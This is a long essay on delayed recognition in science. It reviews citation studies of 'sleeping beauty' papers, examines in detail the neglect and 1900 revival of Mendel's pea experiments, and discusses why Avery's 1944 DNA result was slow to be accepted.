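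Researchers in a new field may also need old data. In 1977 the anthropologist Wayne Zachary described the ties between members of a karate club that had split in two. Hardly anyone cited the paper for about 30 years. In 2002 Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman published a method for finding communities in networks and tested it on Zachary's club, where they already knew how the members had divided. Other network scientists used the same test, and Ke and colleagues date the paper's awakening to 2005. This is a revival, because nobody could have independently rediscovered the friendships in a 1970s club. But network scientists mainly revived the data. Later citations don't show that they took up the paper's theory of how information flows through a group in conflict.

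Garfield's 1955 proposal for a citation index was also revived for a different purpose. It awakened in 2000, and "impact factor" then became much more common in the titles of papers citing it. The impact factor measures how often a journal's papers are cited, and scientists were arguing about its use in evaluating research. The three papers most often cited alongside the proposal are all by Garfield, from 1972, 1999 and 2006. The 1972 paper appeared 28 years before the awakening and the 2006 paper six years after it, so neither is likely to have triggered it.

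In coronavirus research, the trigger for revival came from outside science. For *Sleeping Beauties of Coronavirus Research*, Fazeli-Varzaneh, Ghorbi and colleagues (2021) searched Scopus on 1 September 2020 and found 76,956 documents on coronaviruses since 1965, more than two thirds of them from 2020. Among the 15,363 papers published by 2010, they counted 1,979 sleeping beauties, or 13%. This count is very loose, because a paper qualified if it averaged less than one citation a year in its first decade, with no minimum beauty coefficient. Only 67 of the papers published by 2010, or 0.44%, had a coefficient of 100 or more, but that is over four times the share that reached the lower threshold of 90.5 in Ke's data.

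Citations to the ten highest-scoring papers all peaked in 2020. The top paper, a 2009 study of how SARS affects the heart, received nine citations from 2009 to 2019 and 139 in the first eight months of 2020. Some much older papers were also revived, including a 1968 note in *Nature*. Two papers from before 2000 had each reached an earlier, small peak of six citations, one in 2003, during the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2004, and the other in 2005. Their citations then fell.

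The pandemic certainly caused these awakenings, but it is less clear how much the old papers helped. With 52,443 new documents in eight months, an old paper could gain many citations even if the share of authors who found it useful stayed the same. Fazeli-Varzaneh and colleagues counted citations but did not examine what the citing authors used from the old papers.

### Technology and patents

Van Raan wanted to know whether sleeping beauties might also be neglected inventions. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, he classed more than half of those in physics, chemistry and engineering as application-oriented. Energy research was overrepresented, with 5.4% of the sleeping beauties published from 1992 to 1994 but only 1.7% of all papers in the three fields. Applied physics had almost equal shares, at 7.0% and 6.8%.

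Van Raan then looked for citations to the same kinds of papers in patents, which cite earlier work to show what is new about an invention. Patents cited 16% of the sleeping beauties in physics, 35% in chemistry and 29% in engineering and computer science, compared with about 4% of all papers. Popularity seems to explain these high figures, which van Raan called surprising, and the sleep seems to add nothing. He had selected papers with at least 50 citations in the ten years after their sleep, and patents cite such papers more often anyway. Patents cited 29% of the papers that reached 50 citations in their first ten years and never slept, against about 26% of the sleeping beauties across the three fields.

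A patent citation is also weak evidence that an inventor learned from a paper, because examiners can add references too. In a sample of 57 sleeping beauties cited in patents, only three had an author who was also an inventor on a citing patent.

If technology awakens papers, patent citations should tend to come before the surge in scientific citations. In van Raan's five detailed cases, they came before it three times and after it twice. Two of the three early cases, a 1992 paper on optical fibres and a 1993 paper on a family of drug compounds, each received a first patent citation after four years, and their scientific citations rose about seven years after that. Van Raan suggests that the patent triggered the awakening of the fibre paper but says it clearly did not trigger the other. He also looked at how interest in each topic had developed, but his different conclusions about two papers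 with nearly the same timing show that timing alone is weak evidence of what revived a paper.

*The occurrence of sleeping beauty publications in medical research* reports that patents are citing sleeping papers sooner. Of the patent-cited medical papers that slept for five years, about 25% of those from the 1980s received their first patent citation during the sleep, compared with 70% to 80% of those from the 2000s. Part of this rise arises because the patent data end in 2016. A paper from 2005 had only 11 years to be cited in a patent, so any later first citation is missing from the figures. Van Raan and his co-author Jos Winnink also point to growth in the number of patents and in their references to science. They warn against concluding that technology is increasingly likely to awaken papers before science does.

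### Do novel papers wait longer?

Stent's idea of premature discovery implies that unusual work should take longer to catch on. *Delayed Recognition of Novel Ideas* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 733,648 physics records. It counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that are rarely cited together. Of the papers with highly delayed recognition, 59% were novel, compared with 38% of those recognized at once.

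The difference is in the expected direction, but it would not help much in finding sleeping beauties, since so many immediate successes were novel too. Tao and colleagues also found significant delays for only 33% of highly cited papers, which contradicts their conclusion that most high-impact research faces delayed recognition. Even the 33% is hard to interpret because they measured delay with the beauty coefficient, which rises with a paper's citation peak.

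In *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025), Kedrick, Yang and colleagues looked for a more specific kind of novelty. They built a network of scientific concepts, linking two concepts when a paper first dealt with both. Sometimes a new link closes a loop of concepts with no links across it, and they call the empty middle a knowledge gap. In 1994, for example, Leonard Adleman used DNA to solve a path-finding problem. Earlier papers had connected DNA computation to such problems only through a chain of other topics, and Adleman's paper closed the loop by linking the two directly. A 1997 paper on simulating circuits with DNA then added a link across the loop.

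Fewer than 1% of the 34 million papers studied opened a gap. After five years, gap-opening papers had 6.1% fewer citations than papers that joined no new concepts. They overtook those papers at about eight years and had 31.4% more citations after 20. Papers that joined new concepts without opening a gap followed the same pattern more weakly, with 1.9% fewer citations at first and 6.0% more later.

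A shortfall of 6.1% is too small to call neglect. If an ordinary paper has 50 citations after five years, a gap-opening one has about 47. Gap-opening papers did score higher on a sleeping beauty index, but on average they are only slow starters. Adleman's paper started quickly, with 253 citations in its first five years. Kedrick and colleagues repeated their tests of citation impact and disruption in five other databases, but they do not report repeating the test for delay.

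The results are also correlational. Gap-opening papers tend to join young concepts that later grow in popularity, so their late citations may come from the growth of the topic. The concept labels add some hindsight, because the database applied one standard set to papers from every period. A topic that never became established may have no label, in which case the analysis would miss a paper that tried to open it up.

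### Whether anyone could have predicted an awakening

Miura and colleagues tested whether a prince's citation is already unusual when the prince is published. They divided the number of citations between the two papers' fields by the number expected if citations were spread evenly, so a low ratio means that the fields rarely cite each other. The ratios for princes' citations overlapped heavily with those for random citations, and the averages differed by less than one standard deviation. If revivals came from unusual connections, the princes' ratios should have been low. They conclude that the rarity of a citation cannot predict which papers will awaken.

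They tested only one signal, so a better one may exist, but it would have to be extremely accurate. Their network has 1.2 billion citations and 36,847 princes, so about one citation in 33,000 is a prince's. A test that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 370 false alarms for every prince it found.

The citation rate during the sleep is a somewhat better guide to whether a paper will awaken. In van Raan's physics data, papers that averaged up to one citation a year for five years were about 30 times as likely to awaken as papers with none, though their odds were still very poor. Van Raan says that the rate does not predict later impact, but he compared only papers that had awakened.

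Patent citations might also be an early sign that a paper will be revived. In the medical data, patents had cited 6% of the papers with a five-year sleep before that sleep ended. Judging whether this sign is useful would require the same percentage for the 4.3 million medical papers that had equally few early citations and did not awaken.

Even if a citation reliably came before a surge, it might not have caused it. Miura and colleagues pair a 2008 study of SARS in the brains of mice with a 2020 paper on whether the COVID-19 virus causes breathing failure by invading the brain. The mouse study had 26 citations up to 2019 and 306 by the time they counted. But the pandemic led some researchers to write the 2020 paper and many others to search for work on SARS. Without the 2020 paper, those others would probably still have found the mouse study.

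The co-citation rule may also overstate a prince's influence. It assigns a prince to every sleeping beauty, and the prince can appear up to five years after the surge has begun. The prince's co-citations also rise as more people cite the old paper. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2015 survey of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, is the prince of 18 sleeping beauties, but deep learning was already growing quickly by then. Authors who had found the old papers elsewhere may have cited the survey simply because it was the standard overview.

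Many revivals may have no single trigger. The average medical sleeping beauty gains citations slowly before the steep rise, so interest is already growing when the supposed prince appears.

To measure the effect princes have, researchers would need to compare sleeping beauties with neglected papers that received a similar citation from an equally prominent paper and stayed neglected. If one in ten such citations led to a surge, a prominent author could revive old work just by citing it. If only one in 10,000 did, most princes would be papers that happened to cite the right work shortly before everyone else. Experiments that change which papers people can easily read avoid this problem, but citation records alone do not.

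## Mendel's paper from 1866 to 1900

Besides citation counts, historians trying to explain the long neglect of Gregor Mendel's paper on peas have notes by its most expert early reader and the working papers of one of the botanists who revived it in 1900. The notes and working papers don't fit the usual story, in which a lone monk publishes where nobody will look and three botanists independently make the same discovery 34 years later.

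### The pea experiments

Mendel (1822–1884) was an Augustinian friar and schoolteacher in Brünn, now Brno in the Czech Republic, who had studied physics, mathematics and botany in Vienna. He spent 1854 and 1855 checking that his pea varieties bred true, meaning their offspring always resembled them, then crossed them from 1856 to 1863. De Castro (2016), in *Johann Gregor Mendel*, puts the number of plants at more than 15,000. Mendel followed seven pairs of contrasting traits, such as round and wrinkled seeds, and counted how often each appeared.

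When he crossed round-seeded peas with wrinkled ones, all the hybrid seeds were round. He called the round form dominant and the wrinkled form recessive. When the hybrids fertilised themselves, wrinkled seeds came back, at a rate of about one for every three round ones. Mendel's explanation was that a hybrid makes two kinds of egg cell and two kinds of pollen cell in equal numbers, one kind for each parental trait, and that they unite at random. If A stands for round and a for wrinkled, then in modern notation

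(½A + ½a) × (½A + ½a) = ¼AA + ½Aa + ¼aa

Seeds of types AA and Aa are both round, which gives the 3:1 ratio. The explanation also makes two predictions that don't follow from the ratio alone. A hybrid crossed with a wrinkled-seeded plant should give equal numbers of round and wrinkled seeds. If the plants keep fertilising themselves, the share of hybrids should halve every generation, because AA and aa breed true and only half the offspring of Aa are hybrids. After ten generations, fewer than one plant in a thousand would be a hybrid. Breeders already knew that the descendants of hybrids tend to return to the parental types, and Mendel could now calculate how fast this happens.

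Mendel also reported results that did not fit his rules. When he crossed white-flowered beans with purple-red ones, later generations had flowers in a range of shades, and only occasionally white ones. He suggested that several factors together might determine the colour. Gliboff (2015), in *The Mendelian and Non-Mendelian Origins of Genetics*, reads such passages as outlining a research programme that would start with the simplest crosses and extend the rules to harder cases. Mendel completed little of it. He became abbot of his monastery in 1868, published one more paper on hybrids, about hawkweeds, and had largely given up crossing plants by 1873.

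### Who could have read it

Mendel presented his work in two lectures to the Natural Science Society of Brünn in February and March 1865, and local newspapers reported them. The society printed his paper in its proceedings the following year. According to Gliboff, the journal had over 300 subscribers, besides honorary members and the institutions that exchanged publications with the society, and major European research libraries held copies. Vyskot and Siroky (2022), in *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth*, consider the journal a normal outlet for such work in the 1860s. Mendel also obtained forty offprints and sent some to botanists, but historians know what became of only a few.

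The list in *Eleven references to Mendel before 1900* (Olby and Gautrey, 1968) was incomplete. Mielewczik, Moll and colleagues have since found a sharp comment by Johann Nepomuk Bayer, a railway official and botanist, on Mendel's dominant and recessive traits. Bayer died in 1870, so within about four years of the paper's publication he had read it closely enough to dispute one of its main ideas.

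The most important mention of Mendel's paper was probably in *Die Pflanzen-Mischlinge*, Wilhelm Focke's 1881 handbook on plant hybrids, which summarised Mendel's experiments. Historians think that Focke's book and a bibliography by the American botanist Liberty Hyde Bailey led the botanists of 1900 to the paper. Charles Darwin also had a copy of Focke's book. Publishers then often sold books with the folded edges of the pages still joined, and Fairbanks (2019), in *Mendel and Darwin*, reports that nobody had cut the pages on Mendel in Darwin's copy. Fairbanks thinks this gave rise to a popular but unsupported rumour that Darwin had an unopened offprint of Mendel's paper. Darwin acquired the book little more than a year before he died, so he would have had almost no time to use those pages even if he had cut them.

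Darwin might have heard of Mendel earlier from Carl Nägeli, professor of botany in Munich. Nägeli first wrote to Mendel in February 1867 and to Darwin five weeks later, and he discussed hawkweeds with both. The surviving letters between Nägeli and Darwin do not mention Mendel, but most of Nägeli's are lost.

Mendel's paper was easy to miss, since a dozen or so mentions in 34 years would not have reached most biologists. But anyone who looked up plant hybrids in the standard handbook after 1881 would have found a summary of it, so the claim that nobody could have known of the paper is wrong.

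### Why its readers did not use it

Nägeli knew of the paper but made little of it, so obscurity can't explain his response. *The Full Breadth of Mendel's Genetics* (van Dijk and Ellis, 2016) describes him as the person best placed to see its relevance, because he was the leading authority on natural hybrids. Mendel wrote to him about the peas on New Year's Eve 1866. Dolgin's *The Mendel-Nägeli letters, circa 1866-73* reports that Nägeli noted in the margin that the work was "only empirical and not rational", by which he probably meant that Mendel had found a numerical pattern without deriving it from a theory.

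Nägeli had read the paper and understood enough of it to object more specifically to its central assumption. Mendel held that a quarter of a hybrid's offspring are pure A and will never produce a again. Nägeli thought such a plant must still contain some a, inherited from its hybrid parent, and would sooner or later vary if inbred. The two men therefore disagreed about whether a trait can disappear completely from a line of descent, which further breeding could test. In April 1867 Mendel told Nägeli about a pea variety that had bred true for six generations although its parents differed in four traits.

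Vyskot and Siroky suggest that biologists did not understand Mendel because he applied mathematics to heredity. This may be true of some of them, but others were also crossing organisms and counting the offspring. In 1897 Georg von Guaita reported the grandchildren of a cross between white mice and Japanese "waltzing" mice, which run in circles. There were 36 normal mice and eight waltzers, a ratio of 4.5:1. This is consistent with Mendel's 3:1 ratio, which would give 33 and 11, because a difference of three is about what chance produces with only 44 mice. Small counts like this gave breeders widely varying ratios, and most of them could not tell a real exception from chance. Mendel's large counts solved this problem for peas, but a reader would have had to understand why they mattered.

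Biologists also knew too little about cells to judge his explanation, which requires exactly one pollen cell to unite with one egg cell. In the 1850s Franz Unger, one of Mendel's botany professors in Vienna, taught that the two cells contribute equally, but another, Eduard Fenzl, thought that pollen only nourishes the egg. In 1868 Darwin, relying partly on the French botanist Charles Naudin, still maintained that fertilisation takes more than one pollen grain. Mendel told Nägeli in a letter that he had placed single grains on flowers of *Mirabilis*, the four o'clock plant, and got 18 well-developed seeds. By 1900 the botanist Carl Correns could place Mendel's paired factors in the cell nucleus.

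The lack of a full account of the mechanism behind Mendel's factors is the best reason to call his paper premature in Gunther Stent's sense. But cytologists didn't connect the factors with chromosomes until about 1902, when the revival was already under way. Botanists in 1900 were willing to use Mendel's ratios without such an account, so its absence can't have been the whole obstacle in 1866.

Another explanation, popular but disputed, is that Mendel lost confidence after Nägeli persuaded him to work on hawkweeds, whose hybrids failed to produce the pea ratios. Hawkweed hybrids breed true because the plants form seeds without fertilisation, which nobody knew at the time, so each seedling is a copy of its mother. Fairbanks points out that Mendel expected the hybrids to breed true. His 1866 paper had already distinguished hybrids with variable offspring, such as peas, from constant hybrids,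 such as the willows that Max Wichura had studied.

The hawkweeds could have hurt the paper's reception even if they did not discourage Mendel. He had set out to find a law valid for hybrids in general, and his next publication described a genus in which the pea ratios did not appear. Nägeli, a leading expert on hawkweeds, might well have thought peas were the exception. Mendel was also the only person working on the programme. The hawkweed crosses had almost ruined his eyesight, and his duties as abbot took up more and more of his time.

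### Was it a paper about heredity at all?

In 1979 the historian Robert Olby and the sociologist Augustine Brannigan both argued that it is a mistake to ask why Mendel's paper was neglected. In their view, Mendel belonged to an older tradition of research on hybrids, whose main question was whether crossing can create new species. He cared about the rules of inheritance only as far as they bore on that question. They thought his contemporaries correctly read the paper as a contribution to the study of hybrids, and geneticists later read their own subject into it.

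According to Müller-Wille's *Gregor Mendel and the History of Heredity* (2018), Brannigan also proposed a general theory that events become "discoveries" when scientists later declare them to be, often during disputes over priority or over how to interpret a phenomenon. His main example was the rediscovery of Mendel. The statistician R. A. Fisher had made a related point in 1936, when he wrote that each generation perhaps found in Mendel's paper only what it expected.

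Mendel's paper gives this view some support. Its title mentions hybrids but not heredity, and he used the word "inheritance" only once. He said he was looking for "a generally valid law for the formation and development of hybrids" and hoped it would help settle a question about the evolutionary history of organisms. But *Mendel's controlled pollination experiments in Mirabilis jalapa* quotes a passage in which he described his task as finding the law by which differing traits change from one generation to the next, which is hard to distinguish from a law of inheritance.

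Van Dijk, Weissing and Ellis (2018), in *How Mendel's Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement*, reject the Olby–Brannigan reading, partly because of Mendel's methods. Earlier hybridisers had mostly crossed different species and compared whole plants, whereas Mendel crossed varieties of one species and followed single traits. He also distinguished traits from the "elements" that produce them in the cells. Van Dijk and colleagues also cite Cyrill Napp, the abbot who arranged for Mendel's university studies and had a greenhouse built for his experiments. In 1837 Napp had told a meeting of sheep breeders that the real question was what is inherited and how.

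They also had new evidence in two newspaper articles from July 1861, when Mendel was midway through his pea experiments. The first appeared in *Neuigkeiten*, a Brünn daily, and praised "Professor Mendl" for using artificial fertilisation to produce better vegetables and flowers. Four days later a rival paper, the *Brünner Zeitung*, replied that the reporter had exaggerated. It said that seed catalogues already listed many excellent peas and beans, and that every thinking garden assistant knew how to cross carnations and fuchsias.

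Van Dijk found the articles in digital libraries, although searches for "Mendel" and "Mendl" missed the first one. The software that converted the old German type into searchable text had misread the name once as "Wenol" and once as "Mc »dl". A search for *Befruchtung*, the German word for fertilisation, found the article. Readers of the paper edition had probably missed it for more than 150 years because it had no headline of its own and was part of a column of local news.

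The articles show that Mendel was a well-known local plant breeder with practical aims, which counts against the idea that he cared mainly about the origin of species. They offer much less evidence about whether he was looking for laws of heredity. The first praises the size and taste of his vegetables but mentions no ratios. The second honours "every endeavor to approach truth in a practical manner". Van Dijk and colleagues infer from this phrase that he was working on a scientific question about inheritance, but a polite phrase in a dismissive article is weak evidence for that.

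Mendel could have been studying heredity even if his audience heard a talk on hybrids. The *Brünner Morgenpost* commented on his first lecture that experts considered the pea family unsuitable for hybridisation. Gliboff offers the most convincing explanation of the neglect. He argues that people who followed the literature on crossing knew of too many exceptions to believe in any general law, so they took Mendel's findings as a rule for peas. Wichura's willow hybrids bred true. Johann von Fischer claimed that in crosses between varieties of several rodents, the young always took after the father in colour. The grain breeder Wilhelm Rimpau sometimes saw the same patterns as Mendel in wheat, rye, barley and oats, but not regularly enough to think them general.

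Unlike obscurity, this account can explain why people who had read the paper neglected it. It is still an inference, because few early readers recorded what they thought, and much of the conflicting evidence that Gliboff cites appeared after 1866. But the people who knew this literature best remained cautious even in 1900, as we would expect if Gliboff is right.

### Three botanists in 1900

Hugo de Vries, a Dutch botanist, published first. On 14 March 1900 he submitted a preliminary note to the journal of the German Botanical Society. In it he stated that a hybrid shows only one of two opposed traits and that the two separate when the hybrid forms its pollen and egg cells. He acknowledged Mendel, but said Mendel had shown for the special case of peas what he himself had now established generally.

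Historians still dispute when de Vries read Mendel and how much he took from him. De Castro repeats a suspicion, which he traces to the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant, that de Vries meant to leave Mendel out and mentioned him only after learning that Correns and Erich von Tschermak had acknowledged him. This is hard to believe because Correns submitted his paper on 24 April and Tschermak his on 2 June, so de Vries would have needed private news of their work or a chance to change his text after submitting it. It is easier to believe that he had his own data and recognised the explanation when he read Mendel, which is consistent with the dates.

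Correns crossed peas in Tübingen from 1896 to 1899. He later said that the explanation came to him "like a flash" as he lay awake one morning in the autumn of 1899, and that he found Mendel's paper through Focke's book and read it a few weeks later. His notes contradict his account of when he read it. Rheinberger (1995), in *When Did Carl Correns Read Gregor Mendel's Paper?*, reports a page dated 16 April 1896 that summarises the paper, lists the dominant and recessive traits and records the ratio of three to one.

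Correns need not have been lying. His main interest at the time was xenia, the visible effect of pollen on the seeds and fruit of the mother plant, and in his note he emphasised what Mendel wrote about seeds. He may also have misunderstood the text. Mendel called the offspring of his hybrids their "first generation", but breeders would normally count them as the second generation after the cross. Correns wrote that both traits appear in the first generation, then noted, apparently puzzled, that elsewhere Mendel got only round yellow seeds. Rheinberger thinks Correns didn't see the importance of the paper and may have forgotten it. But Correns may instead have remembered the ratio, and it may have helped him make sense of his own crosses three years later. His records contain almost no explanatory remarks, so it is hard to tell from them which happened.

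Tschermak, the Austrian, often found ratios of 3:1 in his peas as well. According to Mendel, crossing hybrids with the recessive parent should give equal numbers of dominant and recessive offspring, but Tschermak's only two tests gave 1.2:1 and 1.75:1. He avoided the word "segregation" for the separation of traits, and some historians conclude from this that he had not understood Mendel. Gliboff thinks Tschermak was being careful, because he knew Rimpau's results and his own data were ambiguous. Like the other two, Tschermak insisted that he had read Mendel only after reaching his own conclusions.

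### What the old paper contributed

The three botanists who published within three months of each other in 1900 had all read Mendel's paper first, and Correns submitted his account in response to de Vries. Their agreement could have come from this shared source, so it does not prove that the discovery was due in 1900 with or without Mendel. To tell whether this was a revival or an independent rediscovery, we have to look separately at what the paper could have supplied.

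Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, who rediscovered Mendel's work in 1900, had each made their own crosses during the 1890s and seen dominant traits, the return of recessive ones and ratios near 3:1. It is less certain that they explained these results independently, because Correns had Mendel's paper in 1896 and nobody knows how much de Vries took from it. Gliboff argues that they needed Mendel's strategy of treating a few simple crosses as the starting point and explaining the exceptions later. Other breeders had seen the ratios but had not built on them.

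Mendel's paper clearly settled who deserved the credit. Correns remarked sarcastically that he had seen no need to secure priority for a "post-discovery". He quoted Mendel against de Vries, arguing that Mendel had stated one law where de Vries found two and had never proposed a law of dominance. Some historians suspect that Correns credited Mendel so generously partly to keep de Vries from claiming the discovery. In 1925 Correns wrote that it made no difference to science whether people had found the laws anew or had read Mendel and repeated his experiments.

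If every copy of Mendel's paper had been lost, somebody would probably still have published the law of segregation within a few years of 1900, since three botanists already had suitable data. The paper may have saved them some time on the explanation, and it gave them a model to extend, but they still had to do the crosses, which were most of the work. On this evidence, they mainly rediscovered the law, with some help from Mendel's paper.

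Other old reports on breeding are in one respect a clearer case of revival than Mendel's paper, because biologists put their results to direct use. After 1900 the argument over Mendel moved too fast for either side to wait for new experiments, so both went back to reports by Rimpau, von Guaita, von Fischer and others for data. Some of these authors had been at least as obscure as Mendel. Hardly anyone remembers them now, because nobody founded a theory on their results.

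### Bateson and Weldon

William Bateson, a Cambridge zoologist, did more than de Vries to make Mendel's paper the founding text of a science, although de Vries's note started the surge of interest and is therefore the obvious candidate for the prince. Since 1894 Bateson had been arguing that new species arise through large, sudden variations and not by the gradual accumulation of small ones. Traits that passed unblended from parent to offspring fit this argument, and he and the botanist Edith Saunders were already crossing plants to study such traits.

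Bateson introduced Mendel to English readers in 1900, in the published version of a talk to the Royal Horticultural Society. He wrote there of the "rediscovery" of Mendel's law, and Tschermak probably took the word from him. Bateson then wrote an introduction to the first English translation of the paper, and in 1902 he published a book defending Mendel that included translations of both papers on hybrids. In 1906 he named the new field "genetics".

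Mendel's rules also changed what the older literature seemed to show. In a report completed in December 1901, Bateson and Saunders sorted earlier breeding results by whether the rules could explain them. They claimed that Darwin and several breeders must often have been close to the discovery. They said the results that did not fit pointed to further principles that nobody could yet formulate. Conflicting reports that had given readers a reason to doubt Mendel before 1900 thus became questions to investigate.

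W. F. R. Weldon, once a close friend of Bateson's, used the same literature to attack Mendel. He had measured large numbers of crabs and shrimps and believed that evolution works gradually on small differences. *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics* (Davis, 2022) traces the public end of their friendship to Weldon's 1894 review of Bateson's book on variation, so they were already opponents when Mendel's paper reappeared. In 1901 Weldon and the statistician Karl Pearson started the journal *Biometrika*, where Weldon published his critique the next year.

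He accepted that Mendel had described his own peas fairly, but denied that the results applied more widely. He argued that the supposedly distinct colours of peas varied in shade, and that green sometimes dominated yellow instead of the reverse. He also thought that a parent's ancestry affected how strongly it passed on its traits, which Mendel's rules left out. As evidence he cited two reports on rats. Von Fischer had found that the young took after their father in colour, whereas H. Crampe had found that they took after the wild parent, whichever sex it was.

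Bateson could easily explain Crampe's result, since the wild colour was dominant. He responded to von Fischer by attacking his reliability. Von Fischer claimed that his rule had no exceptions among varieties of one species, but when he met an exception, he could reclassify the parents as separate species. Bateson was right that this made the rule impossible to refute.

Weldon soon made a similar complaint about Bateson, that the Mendelians revised their theory to include every counterexample. For example, De Vries proposed that paired factors might separate unequally, and Correns that some factors stay together when the plant forms its reproductive cells. The complaint was serious because a theory that can absorb any result predicts nothing. It failed because some of the revisions led to new predictions. If the factors sit on chromosomes, as cytologists began to argue in about 1902, those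 on the same chromosome should tend to pass to the offspring together, and breeders could check whether they did.

At a meeting in Cambridge in 1904, Bateson attacked the gradualists in his address as president of the zoological section, and he and Weldon argued so fiercely that the chairman told the audience to let them fight it out. Weldon died of pneumonia in 1906, leaving a book on inheritance unfinished. According to *Punnett squares and hybrid crosses*, biologists went on contesting Mendel's laws for at least a decade after 1901. In 1918 Fisher showed that many Mendelian factors acting together can produce the continuous variation that Weldon and Pearson had measured. Mendel had already suggested in 1866 that several factors might produce the shades of his bean flowers.

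## Three other neglected ideas and the explanations offered for them

Mendel's paper faced so many obstacles at once that historians struggle to say which mattered. Three later cases are easier to analyze. Geneticists knew of the 1944 paper that traced a hereditary trait to DNA, but most doubted for years that genes were made of DNA. Geologists argued about continental drift for half a century before accepting it. Several people, mostly unaware of one another, worked out the method now used to train neural networks long before computers were fast enough to show what it could do. These cases provide tests of three general explanations of neglect, which two sociologists and a molecular biologist proposed between 1961 and 1972.

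### Resistance, reputation and prematurity

In 1961, the sociologist Bernard Barber published *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* in *Science*. In the subtitle, he complained that scientists' own resistance to new ideas had not received the scrutiny historians had given to religious and ideological opposition. He attributed this resistance partly to what scientists already believed about nature and proper method, and partly to rank, specialization and membership of rival schools. In one of his examples, the British Association received a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh without his name on it. The committee took the author for a crank and rejected the paper, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

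In 1970 Stephen Cole, also a sociologist, studied how much an author's reputation affects a paper's reception by counting how often papers from the 1963 volume of the *Physical Review* were cited in 1966. Mir and Ausloos summarise his result as showing that a paper's quality determines its reception, although the author's reputation has some effect. Sociologists of the time usually measured quality by citations, which a famous name can raise, so the two influences are hard to separate. Citations three years after publication also can't show much about neglect that lasts for decades.

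In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), Gunther Stent calls a discovery premature when no simple logical steps connect it to accepted knowledge. Such a discovery can be neglected even if no one is prejudiced against it. Stent's example is Michael Polanyi's theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. Polanyi proposed between 1914 and 1916 that the force on a gas molecule depends only on its position near the surface, not on the other molecules there. He had strong experimental evidence, but physicists had just learned how large a part electrical forces play in holding matter together. They assumed that the force here was electrical too, which would make the molecules affect one another. Polanyi believed that he would have lost his career if he had kept defending the theory and published nothing more acceptable.

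In the 1930s quantum mechanics supplied a different account of cohesion, under which his results made sense. But according to Stent, scientists rediscovered the theory only in the 1950s. Prematurity can therefore explain the first fifteen years or so of neglect but not the next twenty, when the new account of cohesion was available. By then the theory had a bad reputation and few people had any reason to look at it again, which is closer to what Barber described.

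The three explanations lead to different expectations. If resistance is the cause, newcomers and outsiders should take up an idea on the existing evidence while established specialists refuse it. If reputation decides, a distinguished author should get a quick hearing. If Stent is right, even open-minded readers won't be able to do much with the idea until something further is known, and other scientists should start using it soon afterwards.

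### DNA and the gene

In 1928 the bacteriologist Fred Griffith injected mice with a mixture of dead virulent pneumococci and live harmless ones. The mice died, and he recovered live virulent bacteria from their blood. Something in the dead bacteria had changed the living ones, and their descendants inherited the change. Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, purified the substance responsible and reported in February 1944 that it was DNA. Its chemical composition matched that of DNA, and enzymes that digest protein or RNA did not inactivate it, but enzyme preparations that broke down DNA did.

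They wrote cautiously, allowing that traces of some other substance might be responsible. If others confirmed the result, they said, nucleic acids must have a biological specificity whose chemical basis was "as yet undetermined". Wyatt (1972), in *When does Information become Knowledge?*, points out that they did not mention genes or mutation in their summary. McCarty's abstract for *Biological Abstracts* appeared under immunology, and a geneticist who looked up "gene", "heredity" or "mutation" in the indexes would not have found the paper. British libraries held 36 copies of the journal that published the paper, at least 20 of them in medical or veterinary libraries.

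Still, the news spread by word of mouth. The Australian virologist Macfarlane Burnet visited Avery before the paper came out and wrote to his wife that Avery had, roughly speaking, isolated a pure gene. Stegenga (2011), in *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene*, counts more than 300 citations of the paper between 1945 and 1954. Many of the early ones came from a handful of scientists, most of whom had worked on transformation themselves, but with about 30 citations a year the paper would fail every test for a sleeping beauty. Citations may even understate how well geneticists knew the work. In *Reply to H. V. Wyatt* (1972), Joshua Lederberg, a founder of bacterial genetics, recalled that Avery's name had become a household word, so geneticists sometimes left out the reference. When he and Edward Tatum announced in 1946 that bacteria can exchange genes, the audience kept asking whether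 they had merely seen another case of Avery's transformation.

Stent did not dispute that geneticists knew the paper, but he claimed they couldn't do much with it. At a 1950 symposium for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics, only one essayist gave Avery's work more than a passing reference, and he doubted that the active substance was pure DNA. Hermann Muller, then the leading theorist of the gene, mentioned neither Avery nor DNA. Stent blamed the tetranucleotide hypothesis, according to which DNA repeats the same four units in the same order everywhere. Such a molecule would be as monotonous as starch and could carry no information. Max Delbrück, who led a group of biologists studying bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, called DNA "so stupid a substance", according to Works in Progress' *How we learned what genes are made of*.

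Muller's silence is weaker evidence than Stent thought, because Wyatt found that Muller had summarised Avery's results in a 1945 lecture to the Royal Society. Muller left open whether the DNA or an attached protein was responsible for them.

The geneticist Bentley Glass gave the fullest reply to Stent in *The Long Neglect of Genetic Discoveries and the Criterion of Prematurity* (1974). He recalls the 1946 Cold Spring Harbor symposium, where McCarty, Harriett Taylor and Avery presented further work and the participants discussed it widely. The participants thought the evidence for DNA was very strong. But transforming a bacterium might take only one gene, and nobody could rule out that one gene's worth of protein had survived the purification, so they suspended judgment. Stegenga thinks this was reasonable, because the chemical tests of the time could miss up to 5% protein, and even a preparation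 that was 99.99% pure could have held millions of protein molecules.

Geneticists also doubted that the result applied to anything beyond pneumococci. Many of them weren't sure that bacteria had genes at all. Glass lists what the next seven years added:

- Lederberg and Tatum showed in 1946 that bacteria recombine hereditary traits, as higher organisms do.
- Erwin Chargaff showed by 1950 that the proportions of the four units in DNA differ between species, which ended the tetranucleotide hypothesis.
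- By 1951 Rollin Hotchkiss had used DNA to transfer penicillin resistance, a trait unrelated to the original one, and other groups had transformed other species.

In 1952, Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase carried out the experiment that convinced most biologists. They labelled the protein of a bacteriophage with radioactive sulphur and its DNA with radioactive phosphorus, let the phage infect bacteria, and removed what remained outside the cells. They found that most of the DNA had entered the bacteria, while most of the protein had stayed outside. Stent thought this result connected Avery's discovery to accepted knowledge. Glass saw it as the last step in eight years of quick and continuous progress, much of it during the recovery from a war.

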